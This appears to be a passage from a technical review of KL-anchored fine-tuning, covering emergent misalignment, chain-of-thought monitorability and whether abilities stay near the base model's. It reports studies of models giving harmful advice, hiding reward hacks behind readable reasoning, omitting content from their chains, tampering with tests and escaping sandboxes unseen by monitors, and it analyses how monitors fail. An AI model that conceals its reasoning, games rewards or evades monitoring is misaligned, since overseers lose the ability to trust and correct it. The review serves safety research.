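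Tools that break a base model's activations into interpretable features usually still work on the tuned version, and in one comparison that Marks and colleagues cite, fewer than 1% of features were new. There is also evidence that a model's prior determines what fine-tuning leaves unspecified. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave. Identical alignment training then gave the models different values.

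But tuned models are not pure predictors. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip. The message asked for help with a dice problem if the coin landed heads and for a plan to poison a city's water if it landed tails. When the model continued the message with the result of the flip, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, its base model typically put the odds near even. The Assistant's preferences had affected the tuned model's prediction of the user's text. Marks and colleagues conclude that the view of fine-tuning as conditioning is somewhat too strong.

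The theorem also doesn't establish the safety conclusion, because the anchored optimum is calculated separately for each prompt. Nothing in that calculation links a model's behaviour on one prompt to its behaviour on another. That the model has a single character across prompts is an added assumption about how networks generalise. This assumption matters most for safety, because developers want to know what a model will do on prompts they never tried.

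### A harmful character within easy reach

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence both that character carries over between prompts and that this can be dangerous. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, told users to electrocute themselves and advocated human eradication.

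On the persona account, someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely to be malicious in general, so training on such code makes the model give more weight to malicious characters. A low prior on those characters does little to prevent this. Suppose a malicious adviser is twice as likely as an honest but incompetent one to write each bad answer in the training data. Even if the malicious adviser starts out a million times less likely, an ideal Bayesian needs only 20 answers to consider the two equally likely, and the usual datasets have about 6,000.

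Context affects the results roughly as this account predicts. Marks and colleagues note that training on insecure code does not produce broad misalignment if the user explicitly asks for insecure code, since writing it is then only obedience. A related method, inoculation prompting, trains the model on the bad examples under an instruction to misbehave, but it does not always work so well. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tests a training prompt that tells the model it is an evil assistant. The prompt prevented broad misalignment in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in a 7-billion-parameter one trained on bad legal advice it only reduced harmful answers to general questions from 25% to 16%.

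The change in weights can also be small. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reproduced the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-one adapter, about the smallest adjustment to the weights that the common fine-tuning method allows. A small change in weights doesn't guarantee a small KL divergence, but the divergence can be small too. In Kaczér and colleagues' legal experiment, harmful answers to general questions rose from 0.08% to 25.3%. A policy could make that change with a divergence of only 1.2 nats per response, for which an anchor at β = 0.1 would deduct 0.12 points of reward. So the tuned model may not keep the base model's character even if it stays close to its starting point.

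### Disputes over cause, robustness and measurement

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully and measured how far each lay from the harmful training data in the starting model's internal activations. Prompts closer to that data tended to get more harmful answers after training, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Distance made no such difference when they instead prompted models to play an evil character. Presenting the same content as code to complete instead of as advice reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

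The correlation looks stronger than it would for single prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the best layer of each model. Even so, the result counts against the view that training switches the model completely to one evil character. It still fits a weaker persona view, in which training makes the model more likely to play a malicious adviser, especially when someone asks for advice. Either way, the starting model's activations help predict where the harm will spread.

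Narrow fine-tuning also does more than strip away safety training and expose the pretrained model underneath. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared misaligned models with the pretrained model on 1,414 everyday questions and 320 designed to test harmfulness. Their scores correlated at about 0.30, so the pretrained model's scores account for only 9% of the variation between questions. Activations from before the harmful fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation, so the model's earlier state does partly shape what it becomes.

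In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and further training on risky advice did not misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the realigned model could become misaligned again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers claimed. Their experiment is stronger evidence against quick realignment than against emergent misalignment, which they reproduced, and it covers only one model.

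The usual measurement is also crude. Most studies ask a few open questions, have a language model score the answers for alignment and coherence, and report the share of coherent answers that score below an alignment threshold. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such studies need stronger evidence before anyone uses them to make decisions about deployment or regulation. Domingues and colleagues report that rescoring identical answers with another judge or threshold shifts the rate substantially.

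Domingues and colleagues built a larger test and applied it to eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 datasets. The test has 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, and excludes items on the subject of the training data. They express each change as a fraction of the room left for the behaviour to get worse, so 1 is the worst possible result. The average ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Both extremes need caution because Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points of general ability, which may explain part of its score, and the fine-tuning method reached only some of the Qwen model's unusual architecture. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed, so the harmful content caused the effect.

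Fine-tuning on insecure code, the dataset that began this research, produced a rate of 0.00 on the original eight questions across these models, but discrimination rose by 0.18. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. If all the harmful datasets brought out the same bad character, the behaviours should rise in similar proportions. They do so only when misalignment is already severe. Otherwise, different data bring out different faults, so someone who knows that a tuned model has taken on a bad character still doesn't know which one.

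### A KL penalty against the spread

Kaczér and colleagues tested whether a company that sells fine-tuning could prevent emergent misalignment by penalizing KL divergence from its original, safety-trained model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers in four subjects. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers that were coherent, on general questions and on new questions in the trained subject.

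| Training data | General questions, no penalty | General questions, KL penalty | Trained subject, no penalty | Trained subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.6 |

The penalty cut harm on general questions by more than 90% in every subject. It also cut harm in the trained subject by 31% to 62%, which is a drawback in this experiment because the harmful answers stand in for whatever narrow behaviour a customer wants to teach. The two effects may be connected. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually grows as a model fits its harmful training data more closely, so a penalty that weakens learning would reduce harm on general questions even if it did nothing else to preserve the base model's character.

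The penalty's effect on harmless tasks varied widely. With the penalty, the model failed to learn algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, scoring 0% or 1%, compared with 30% to 38% without it. On questions in Faroese, a language that barely appeared in its training data, the model scored slightly higher with the penalty (44.6%) than without it (41.6%). Reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics reached 87.7% with the penalty and 90.7% without it. All figures here and in the table come from single runs, except those for grade-school mathematics. The results suggest that the penalty hurts much more when a task contradicts what the model already does than when the task is merely new.

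Kaczér and colleagues measured the KL divergence on the harmful training data, where penalising it directly opposes what the model is being trained to learn. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues measured it on separate data. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and penalised divergence from the original model on about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. This gave a better trade-off between learning the medical task and staying aligned elsewhere than mixing the same examples into the training data. Mixing them in improved general alignment only when they gave the examples extra weight. A likely reason is that ordinary training on an example only teaches the model to reproduce one answer, while the KL penalty keeps the whole distribution of possible answers close to the original model's.

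The protection covered only the kinds of prompt included in the protective data. In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model got better at mathematics but also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong. Adding examples that corrected users about capital cities did not prevent this on divisor problems, but adding examples about divisors did. Results varied a good deal between runs, but the pattern matters for any safety case because a developer can't provide protective examples for every kind of prompt the model will receive.

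*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) shows the trade-off most clearly, in a setting where one model picks up another's harmful tendencies by training on its outputs. As the researchers raised the weight on the KL penalty from 0.5 to 5, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 26.3% to 3.6%, but the loss of fidelity to the intended training grew from 0.7 to 12.3 percentage points. A narrower penalty, applied only along one internal direction linked to the harmful trait, brought the misalignment rate to 6.5% with no loss of fidelity, although that rate varied widely between runs.

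Kaczér and colleagues also found a better method than the KL penalty. They added 5% ordinary instruction data, choosing examples to which the aligned model assigned much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did. Harmful answers to general questions fell to between 0.3% and 1.5%, and the model learned its narrow task as well as it did without any defence. The KL penalty kept answers more coherent, but staying close to the original model is evidently not the only way to preserve its character, or the way that interferes least with learning the task.

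### With the prior inverted, or absent

Adding a surprisal bonus stronger than the anchor raises the reference model's probabilities to a negative power. The result is still the reference's probability of each output times some factor, but the factor now depends on the reference model and is largest for the outputs that model gives the lowest probability. Evidence doesn't work like this, since how strongly a fingerprint implicates a suspect doesn't depend on how likely the detective already thought the suspect was to be guilty.

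Repeating the update makes the difference clear. If a developer conditions on a reward, resets the reference model to the result and conditions on the same reward again, the policy moves further in the same direction. Suppose instead that the surprisal bonus is twice as strong as the anchor and each round trains to the optimum. The first round gives a policy proportional to exp(r/β)/π₀. The second round divides exp(r/β) by that policy, which gives back the original model, π₀, so the reward has no net effect after two rounds.

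The tuned model also loses its link to familiar characters. The reference model's probability of a text is a weighted sum over its characters, so a text can be extremely improbable only if every character with much weight would hardly ever write it. An inverted prior favours such text. If a fluency check removes the gibberish, the remaining text comes from the rarest characters, about whom people know least. A reward for the divergence itself replaces the mixture of characters with a single output per prompt.

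Unlike a reward for distance, unanchored training doesn't push the tuned model away from the base model, though it removes the formal reason for them to resemble each other. In practice, training starts at the reference model and stops after a limited number of steps, so the tuned model can still end up close to it. Most of the fine-tuning that produced emergent misalignment had no KL penalty, and the starting model's activations still partly predicted the outcome. Marks and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on a penalty either. Networks tend to reuse abilities they already have, and a model that can simulate people can easily fit training on helpful conversations by reusing that ability. Claude Opus 4.6 still behaves much like a base model outside the chat format. When Marks and colleagues gave it the bare sentence "Please write me a poem about cats", it treated the sentence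 as part of a data file and wrote the rest.

These observations are about the amount and kind of training that developers use now. Marks and colleagues expect that much more training after pretraining would make models less like their base, although they did not notice the resemblance weakening in 2025, when that training grew substantially. An unanchored model's resemblance to its base needs testing after each large run, since nothing in the objective would restore it.

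In split training, the model's character may change beyond the data where the developer rewards distance. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs* that narrow unlearning can misalign a model broadly. A penalty on the remaining data should limit this change mainly on prompts that resemble that data, as Azarbal and colleagues' penalty did.

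## The argument that written reasoning stays readable

Overseers could worry less about a tuned model's character if they could read its plans. A model that writes a chain of thought gives them something to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, calls this a unique opportunity for safety, because people or other models can check the text for an intent to misbehave. The paper also warns that the opportunity may be fragile. A KL anchor looks like a way to protect it:

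1. The reference model learned to reason by imitating human writing, so its chains of thought are in ordinary language.
2. The anchor keeps the tuned policy's chains close to the reference's.
3. People and other models can therefore read the tuned policy's chains.
4. Anyone who can read a chain can tell what the model is about to do.

The argument's last step requires more than readable text. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists five conditions for useful monitoring. The model must need its chain of thought for hard problems, the chain must be readable, it must match the computation that produced the answer, a monitor must catch harm in it, and reading it must add something to watching the model's actions alone. A KL penalty compares probabilities of text, so of these five conditions it acts directly only on readability.

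### What an anchor does to reasoning text

The KL penalty is well suited to keeping written reasoning readable, because a private shorthand adds divergence at almost every token. If the shorthand adds 1 nat per token, a 2,000-token chain of thought diverges from the reference model by 2,000 nats. Even at β = 0.001, far below the usual range, this subtracts 2 points of reward, twice the usual reward for a correct answer.

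There is also an exact result when the reward depends only on the final answer, as it does in most RLVR. Chains that lead to the same answer then earn the same reward, so the anchored optimum keeps the reference's proportions among them:

π*(chain | prompt, answer) = π₀(chain | prompt, answer)

for every positive β. Among responses that reach a given answer, the reasoning is exactly as readable as it was under the reference.

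The same identity implies that anchored training preserves some of the link between what a model writes and what it does. Suppose that in 100,000 responses to a coding task, the reference model tampers with the tests in ten, and in nine of those it first writes that it will. If announced and unannounced tampering pass equally often, 90% of the tampering at the anchored optimum is still announced in writing, however common tampering has become.

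Both results depend on the reference. If the reference solves a hard problem only once in 10,000 tries, and those successes come from garbled or bilingual chains, the optimal policy normally writes such chains. If the reference is a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning whose language has already changed, the anchor preserves the change. An anchor also hardly penalises a policy for leaving something out. If the reference mentions some plan in 90% of its chains, a policy that never mentions the plan but otherwise matches the reference's remaining 10% is only 2.3 nats from the reference, no matter how long the chains are.

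### Language drift under outcome rewards

Language drift occurs when a model develops wording that is unusual, ungrammatical or, at worst, unreadable to people. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) gives a mild example from the dialect that users associate with Anthropic's Claude models, in which "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" means that only owners can merge. A severe example is the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 in one evaluation, which included the fragments "But forging above" and "Ear illusions". Sullivan and Koller also cite an earlier finding that removing the illegible parts of a reasoning trace considerably harms performance, which suggests that the model was using them.

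They define the language drift of a policy π as

LD(π) = average over prompts of KL( human text ‖ π )

where both distributions cover the chain and the answer together. Nobody can compute the human distribution, so it serves only as a fixed point for proofs.

Their first theorem is that RLVR permits unlimited drift when it rewards only the final answer. They model a training run as any sequence of policies whose expected reward never falls. For each prompt, they pick the chain of reasoning that people are least likely to write and follow it with the answer most likely to be right. They then mix the starting model with a policy that always produces this pair. As the weight on that policy grows, expected reward never falls, but drift grows without limit because the mixture's probability of producing anything else people write approaches zero.

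The construction correctly shows that a reward that doesn't depend on the chain of reasoning can't penalize any chain. But the drift is infinite because the model collapses onto one output, not because the chain is strange. It would still grow without limit if the chain were an exemplary solution in perfect English.

The second theorem gives a finite limit on drift under supervised fine-tuning. Sullivan and Koller model this training as a sequence of policies whose fit to the training examples never gets worse. Such a policy can't abandon what the examples contain, so if the examples are a fixed distance from human text, the policy can't move infinitely far from it either. But the limit is too loose to keep text readable. It grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the training data. If one chain of 500 tokens is 1 nat per token more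 likely in human writing, that ratio is at least e^500, or about 10^217.

Neither theorem covers training with an anchor to the reference model, but the formula for the optimal anchored policy gives a bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that policy never divides an output's reference probability by more than exp(1/β), so its language drift exceeds the reference's by at most 1/β, or 20 nats at β = 0.05. A policy that hasn't reached the optimum has no such limit, because the usual penalty stays finite even when the policy gives an output zero probability.

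### Whether limiting drift limits reward

Taken at face value, the third theorem would be the most worrying. Sullivan and Koller prove that for any limit on language drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers must accept increasing drift to keep advancing with RLVR, and that monitorability can't improve at the frontier without harming performance.

The proof starts from the best policy, which always gives the answer most likely to be correct. People sometimes give other answers, and the best policy assigns those a probability of zero, so its drift is infinite. Mixing a little of this policy into any policy with finite drift raises the reward and keeps the drift finite. If the original policy had the highest reward possible within a drift limit, the mixture must exceed that limit.

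This proof does not involve the wording of the chain. The definition puts human text first in the divergence, so it measures how much a model has stopped writing what people write, including their mistakes. A model that always gives the correct answer in perfect English has infinite divergence, because it never makes those mistakes. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90% of the time, and compare five models. The first three write both right and wrong solutions exactly as people do, but are wrong less often. The other two mix human writing with a code that people never use.

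| Model | Language drift |
|---|---|
| Ordinary English, wrong 1% of the time | 0.14 nats |
| Ordinary English, wrong once in a million | 1.06 nats |
| Ordinary English, never wrong | Infinite |
| Private code half the time, otherwise human text | 0.69 nats |
| Private code 99% of the time, otherwise human text | 4.6 nats |

By this measure, a model that writes half its responses in an unreadable code has drifted less than one that writes plain English and errs once in a million. Greater accuracy also adds little drift until errors are extremely rare. In the example, each tenfold cut in errors adds about 0.23 nats, so a limit of a few nats would allow almost any useful level of accuracy.

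Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from changed answers, but reply that changing the answers while keeping the same chains of reasoning is still language drift. On a task that people mostly fail, human text mostly pairs wrong reasoning with wrong answers. If a model kept the wrong reasoning and followed it with right answers, the words would have to mean something different. That is true, but the model could also write correct reasoning, which people seldom produce on such a task but can follow when they see it, as most students can with most of the proofs they read.

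The theorem doesn't show that reasoning must become illegible for reward to rise. Whether it tends to is an empirical question, and Sullivan and Koller say they haven't yet tested the theorem in experiments and don't know how steep the trade-off between readability and reward is. They cite only one case as evidence of a trade-off, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that switched between English and Chinese. A language-specific penalty made its text more readable but lowered its performance. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing languages is real drift, since bilingual people do it too.

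### Thirty runs on small models

Their experiments address the narrower question of whether RLVR makes reasoning harder to follow than supervised fine-tuning. They trained three base models (Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B) on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with written solutions. For each model and training method, they searched for the best settings and then repeated the best run with five random seeds, for a total of 30 runs. The RLVR runs used DAPO, the recipe that dropped GRPO's KL term.

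To measure legibility, they cut each chain off at ten points, from the start to 90% of its length, and had three small instruction-tuned models read what remained and guess the final answer without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's final answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In a second test, the readers were the other runs of the same model under the same training method, to see whether separate runs had drifted in the same direction.

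Each gap in the table is the area between the two legibility curves, and a negative number means RLVR chains were harder to follow. Because the two methods reached different accuracies, Sullivan and Koller also compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model: first of several answers correct | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model: last answer correct | 2% | 1% | 20% |
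| Accuracy after RLVR | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Legibility gap, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility gap, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Gap with sister runs as readers, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Gap with sister runs as readers, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

Llama's and Gemma's reasoning became harder to follow under RLVR than under supervised training, but Qwen's did not. Sullivan and Koller attribute the difference to what the base models could already do. After answering the question, all three made up another one and answered that too, and the scoring program read only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was often right, so about two-thirds of its gain came from learning to stop, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn to solve the problems. Since reinforcement learning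 tends to find solutions near its starting point, Sullivan and Koller argue that it changes a model's language when the model must find new behaviour, but not when the base model already has the skill.

If each run drifts in its own direction, as the sister-run results suggest, a developer can't count on another model trained on the same data to read the written reasoning.

This evidence is suggestive but thin, since it covers only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy. The experiment also compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on human-written solutions, which may have taught the models an unusually clear style, rather than with the base models' own chains. Some of the gap could therefore exist because supervised fine-tuning added clarity and RLVR didn't. The RLVR chains that Sullivan and Koller print are clumsy but readable. In one, a dog's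 grooming costs $100 before a discount, and the model calls this "the total cost of the dog" but still gets the right answer. In every run, replacing a chain with one from another problem made the original answer much less likely, which shows that the models use their chains. But no run had an anchor, so we can't tell from this experiment whether one would have closed the gap.

### Frontier training runs

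Evidence from large models mostly concerns monitorability, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating. The study used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the behaviour changed. Others check whether the monitor can identify which of a few known methods the model used to solve a problem, or predict a measurable fault in its output. Monitoring the chain of thought worked better than monitoring only actions and answers in almost every setting, and longer chains were easier to monitor.

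If RLVR pushed language steadily away from human text, monitorability should fall as training goes on. OpenAI tracked monitorability through two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps and then changed little. The researchers had listed "spurious drift" from noise in training and limits on reasoning length, which encourage a model to write less, as possible causes of a decline. They warn that two runs are few and that much larger ones might behave differently.

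Pretraining had a clearer effect. The team trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of 100, then gave each the same kind of reinforcement learning. A small model that reasoned at length could often match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and slight loss of ability from using the smaller model a "monitorability tax". Each model was trained only once, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

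By autumn 2026, monitoring had become harder. Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI reported a marked drop in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, which can also complete many more tasks than earlier models without a chain of thought. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, even though it described the model's chains of thought as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation".

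### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A model can do some of its reasoning in its internal activations without writing it down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng's account of the report (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控*, 2026). The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

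The ability to do tasks without a chain of thought seems to come largely from pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that base models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, can do more without a chain, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about perplexity from several developers' published figures.

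Anchoring a model to a reference can't remove the reference's ability to reason silently, because a model with zero divergence has all of that ability. A reference built on a better base model also needs less written reasoning. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests that models that reason without a written chain may drift from human patterns of thought, because human text no longer constrains that reasoning. A divergence penalty would detect this drift only if the drift changed the model's output probabilities.

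Models can also leave things out of the chains they do write. In AISI's tests, recent models were better than older ones at omitting specified content from their reasoning on request, though they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The effect of training on this skill is unclear. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the skill, which it calls controllability, was low and fell quickly with more post-training. In its November study, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can raise it. The two results may differ because the training recipes differed. In both cases the researchers asked models to control their chains, so the results are weak evidence of how often models do so unprompted.

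AISI tested whether models could escape several simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. When told to escape the weakest one, Claude Mythos 5.2 got out without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which it refused, and the model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The result makes readable chains of thought more valuable, because monitoring actions alone now misses more, but it doesn't measure whether chains are readable.

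### Readable chains that hide a hack

Misplaced rewards can also make a chain of thought useless while its language stays normal. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) trained three open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters on tasks where the reward contradicted the instructions. One task set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. Another asked the model to judge two answers that people liked equally, and the reward favoured choosing the one written by Gemini. In the third task, a program earned the reward only if it passed some of its tests and failed others. They also trained control models on the correct reward.

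The misdirected models exceeded the word limit every time, favoured Gemini at least 93% of the time and wrote partly broken code at least 59% of the time. A monitor that read their chains of thought flagged only 18% of these hacks on average. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues on OpenAI's 2025 evaluations, had introduced a score from 0 to 1 for this kind of monitoring, and a version of it averaged 0.13. On the length task, models reasoned in plain English about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times the allowed length.

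These runs had no KL penalty, but one probably would not have helped. When a model exceeds a word limit before this kind of training, it has probably misjudged the length while trying to obey, so the reasoning that leads to its long answers already describes obeying the limit. The optimum under a KL penalty would keep that reasoning and make the long answers more common. In the tampering example, by contrast, the reference model's reasoning usually described the tampering beforehand.

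Telling the model what it was being rewarded for did help. Yan and Hewitt had a language model infer the real reward from a sample of scored responses, then put its description into the training prompts. Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the metric, and the chains of thought began to include sentences such as "We need to produce buggy solution". In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead trained models to make their chains of thought as informative as possible about their outputs. This restored most or all of the lost monitorability in three models whose chains had been deliberately degraded, and it also improved monitorability in models whose chains had not been.

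Rewarding or punishing what a chain of thought contains is riskier. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google DeepMind's analysis of a small run that trained on the chain. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run that hid the chain from the scorer, the model kept mentioning hacking at roughly the same rate. OpenAI accidentally graded the chains of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A little of this training may do no visible harm, but developers have good reason to avoid it.

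### How much of the decline is drift

No study divides the recent decline among its causes, but the evidence suggests that stronger pretraining, new architectures and unwritten reasoning contributed more than drift in language. Monitorability barely changed during OpenAI's two reinforcement learning runs, where drift should have appeared. Models' ability to work without a chain of thought grows with the quality of the base model, before any fine-tuning. Argon's chains of thought are reportedly legible, and those in Yan and Hewitt's length task were in ordinary English.

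Drift could still be a larger problem than these results suggest. The monitors are language models and may understand odd text that people can't, so monitorability scores could stay high even when human readers can no longer follow the reasoning. Partly for this reason, Davies and Bearman want developers to publish a separate legibility score. Without one, outsiders depend on anecdotes such as the GPT-5 fragments. If Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis is right, drift also grows on tasks that are new to the base model, which make up a growing share of frontier training.

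The anchor therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the four-step argument claims. If the reference model's language is readable, the anchor gives a strong reason to expect the fine-tuned model's language to be readable too. But it doesn't make the model write down reasoning it can do silently, and it keeps the model's written reasoning consistent with its actions only to the extent that the reference model's was.

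### Unanchored, reversed and split training

Without an anchor to the base model, a reward for final answers gives the same score to a clear chain of thought and a garbled one that reaches the same answer. Readability then depends on the model's existing habits, how new the task is and what else the developer rewards. OpenAI's two runs are decent evidence that these habits can last through a lot of training. But nothing corrects the language if it drifts, so the developer has to keep measuring its readability.

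A surprisal reward on reasoning text directly rewards unusual language. The shorthand that lowered an anchored policy's score by 2 points at β = 0.001 raises the score by 2 points when the developer rewards surprisal at the same strength, so a wrong answer in the shorthand scores higher than a right one in plain English. Checking the final answer removes the wrong answers but not the shorthand. A cap such as the one Maniparambil and colleagues use keeps the surprisal reward small, but most of a mathematics response is reasoning, so the reward still favours odd wording there.

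The reward also favours concealment wherever the reference model tends to be open about what it is doing. In the tampering example, if the announced and silent routes are one response each, a surprisal bonus twice as strong as the anchor inverts the odds between them, and the silent share of the tampering rises from 10% to 90%.

A developer might try to avoid both problems by anchoring the chain to the base model and rewarding distance only in the answer. The chain would then stay readable, but an answer is most surprising, given the reasoning before it, when it doesn't follow from that reasoning. The bonus would therefore reward the model for acting against its written reasoning, and a monitor reading the chain would find nothing unusual. If the developer instead anchors the model on some prompts and rewards distance on others, the chains on the anchored prompts stay readable, but a monitor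 tested only on those prompts could fail on the others.

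## Exploration, and the argument that abilities stay near the base model's

Reading a model's reasoning can catch dangerous behaviour as it happens. Developers also test what a model can do before they release it, and it would save them a lot of work if test results from before fine-tuning still held afterwards. Two claims support that hope:

- **The ceiling claim:** fine-tuning only draws out what the base model can already do, so thorough tests of the base model set an upper limit on the tuned one.
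- **The retention claim:** a model that moves only a little during fine-tuning keeps its old abilities and safeguards.

Exploration rewards put pressure on both, because they pay a model for trying solutions it would otherwise seldom reach.

### Success in at least one of many tries

Researchers usually test the ceiling claim with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 1% success rate, pass@k is 0.01 at k = 1 and 0.92 at k = 256.

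Fine-tuning can move these two scores in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10% of the time, and fine-tuning raises one to 90% and lowers the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. Yue and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in RLVR, according to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary RLVR often raised pass@1, but with many tries the trained models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the base model bounds what RLVR can achieve.

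Pass@k can make a base model look better than it is. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 tries. Cai and colleagues cite other studies that score the reasoning as well as the answer and have results more favourable to RLVR.

The opposite error matters more for safety. If the base model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a policy only 4.5 nats from the base model could solve the problem every time. The ceiling claim holds only if the base model's failures predict the tuned model's failures, and 256 failures are not enough to make that prediction.

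### Where RLVR stops learning

Cai and colleagues offer an explanation for Yue and colleagues' result. GRPO scores each response by subtracting its group's average reward from its own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If every response in the group fails, every score is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. When the model rarely solves a problem, its groups seldom include a success, so RLVR mostly trains the model on problems it can already solve occasionally, whether or not the objective includes an anchor.

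In their own runs on five models, ordinary RLVR changed average pass@256 by −0.5 percentage points. To raise it, they then tried three rounds of a different procedure. In each round, they sampled every problem 256 times and picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 tries and ten that it did not solve at all. They trained the model on a teacher model's worked solutions to those 20 problems, then ran GRPO. Pass@256 ended 9.8 points above that of the starting models. The teacher added outside information, so this isn't evidence about reinforcement learning alone. But a developer who relies on tests of the base model should still worry that a few dozen worked examples, followed by ordinary training, can increase what the model is able to solve.

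ProRL (2025) is the main evidence that reinforcement learning can raise the base model's success rate over many tries without a teacher. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as prolonged training with periodic resets of the reference model, and reports that it lifted success over many tries above the base model's on a variety of reasoning tasks. This is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found in ordinary runs, because a long run has time to turn rare successes into common ones and then build on them. The resets let the trained model keep moving away from the base model.

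### Four tokens in a hundred

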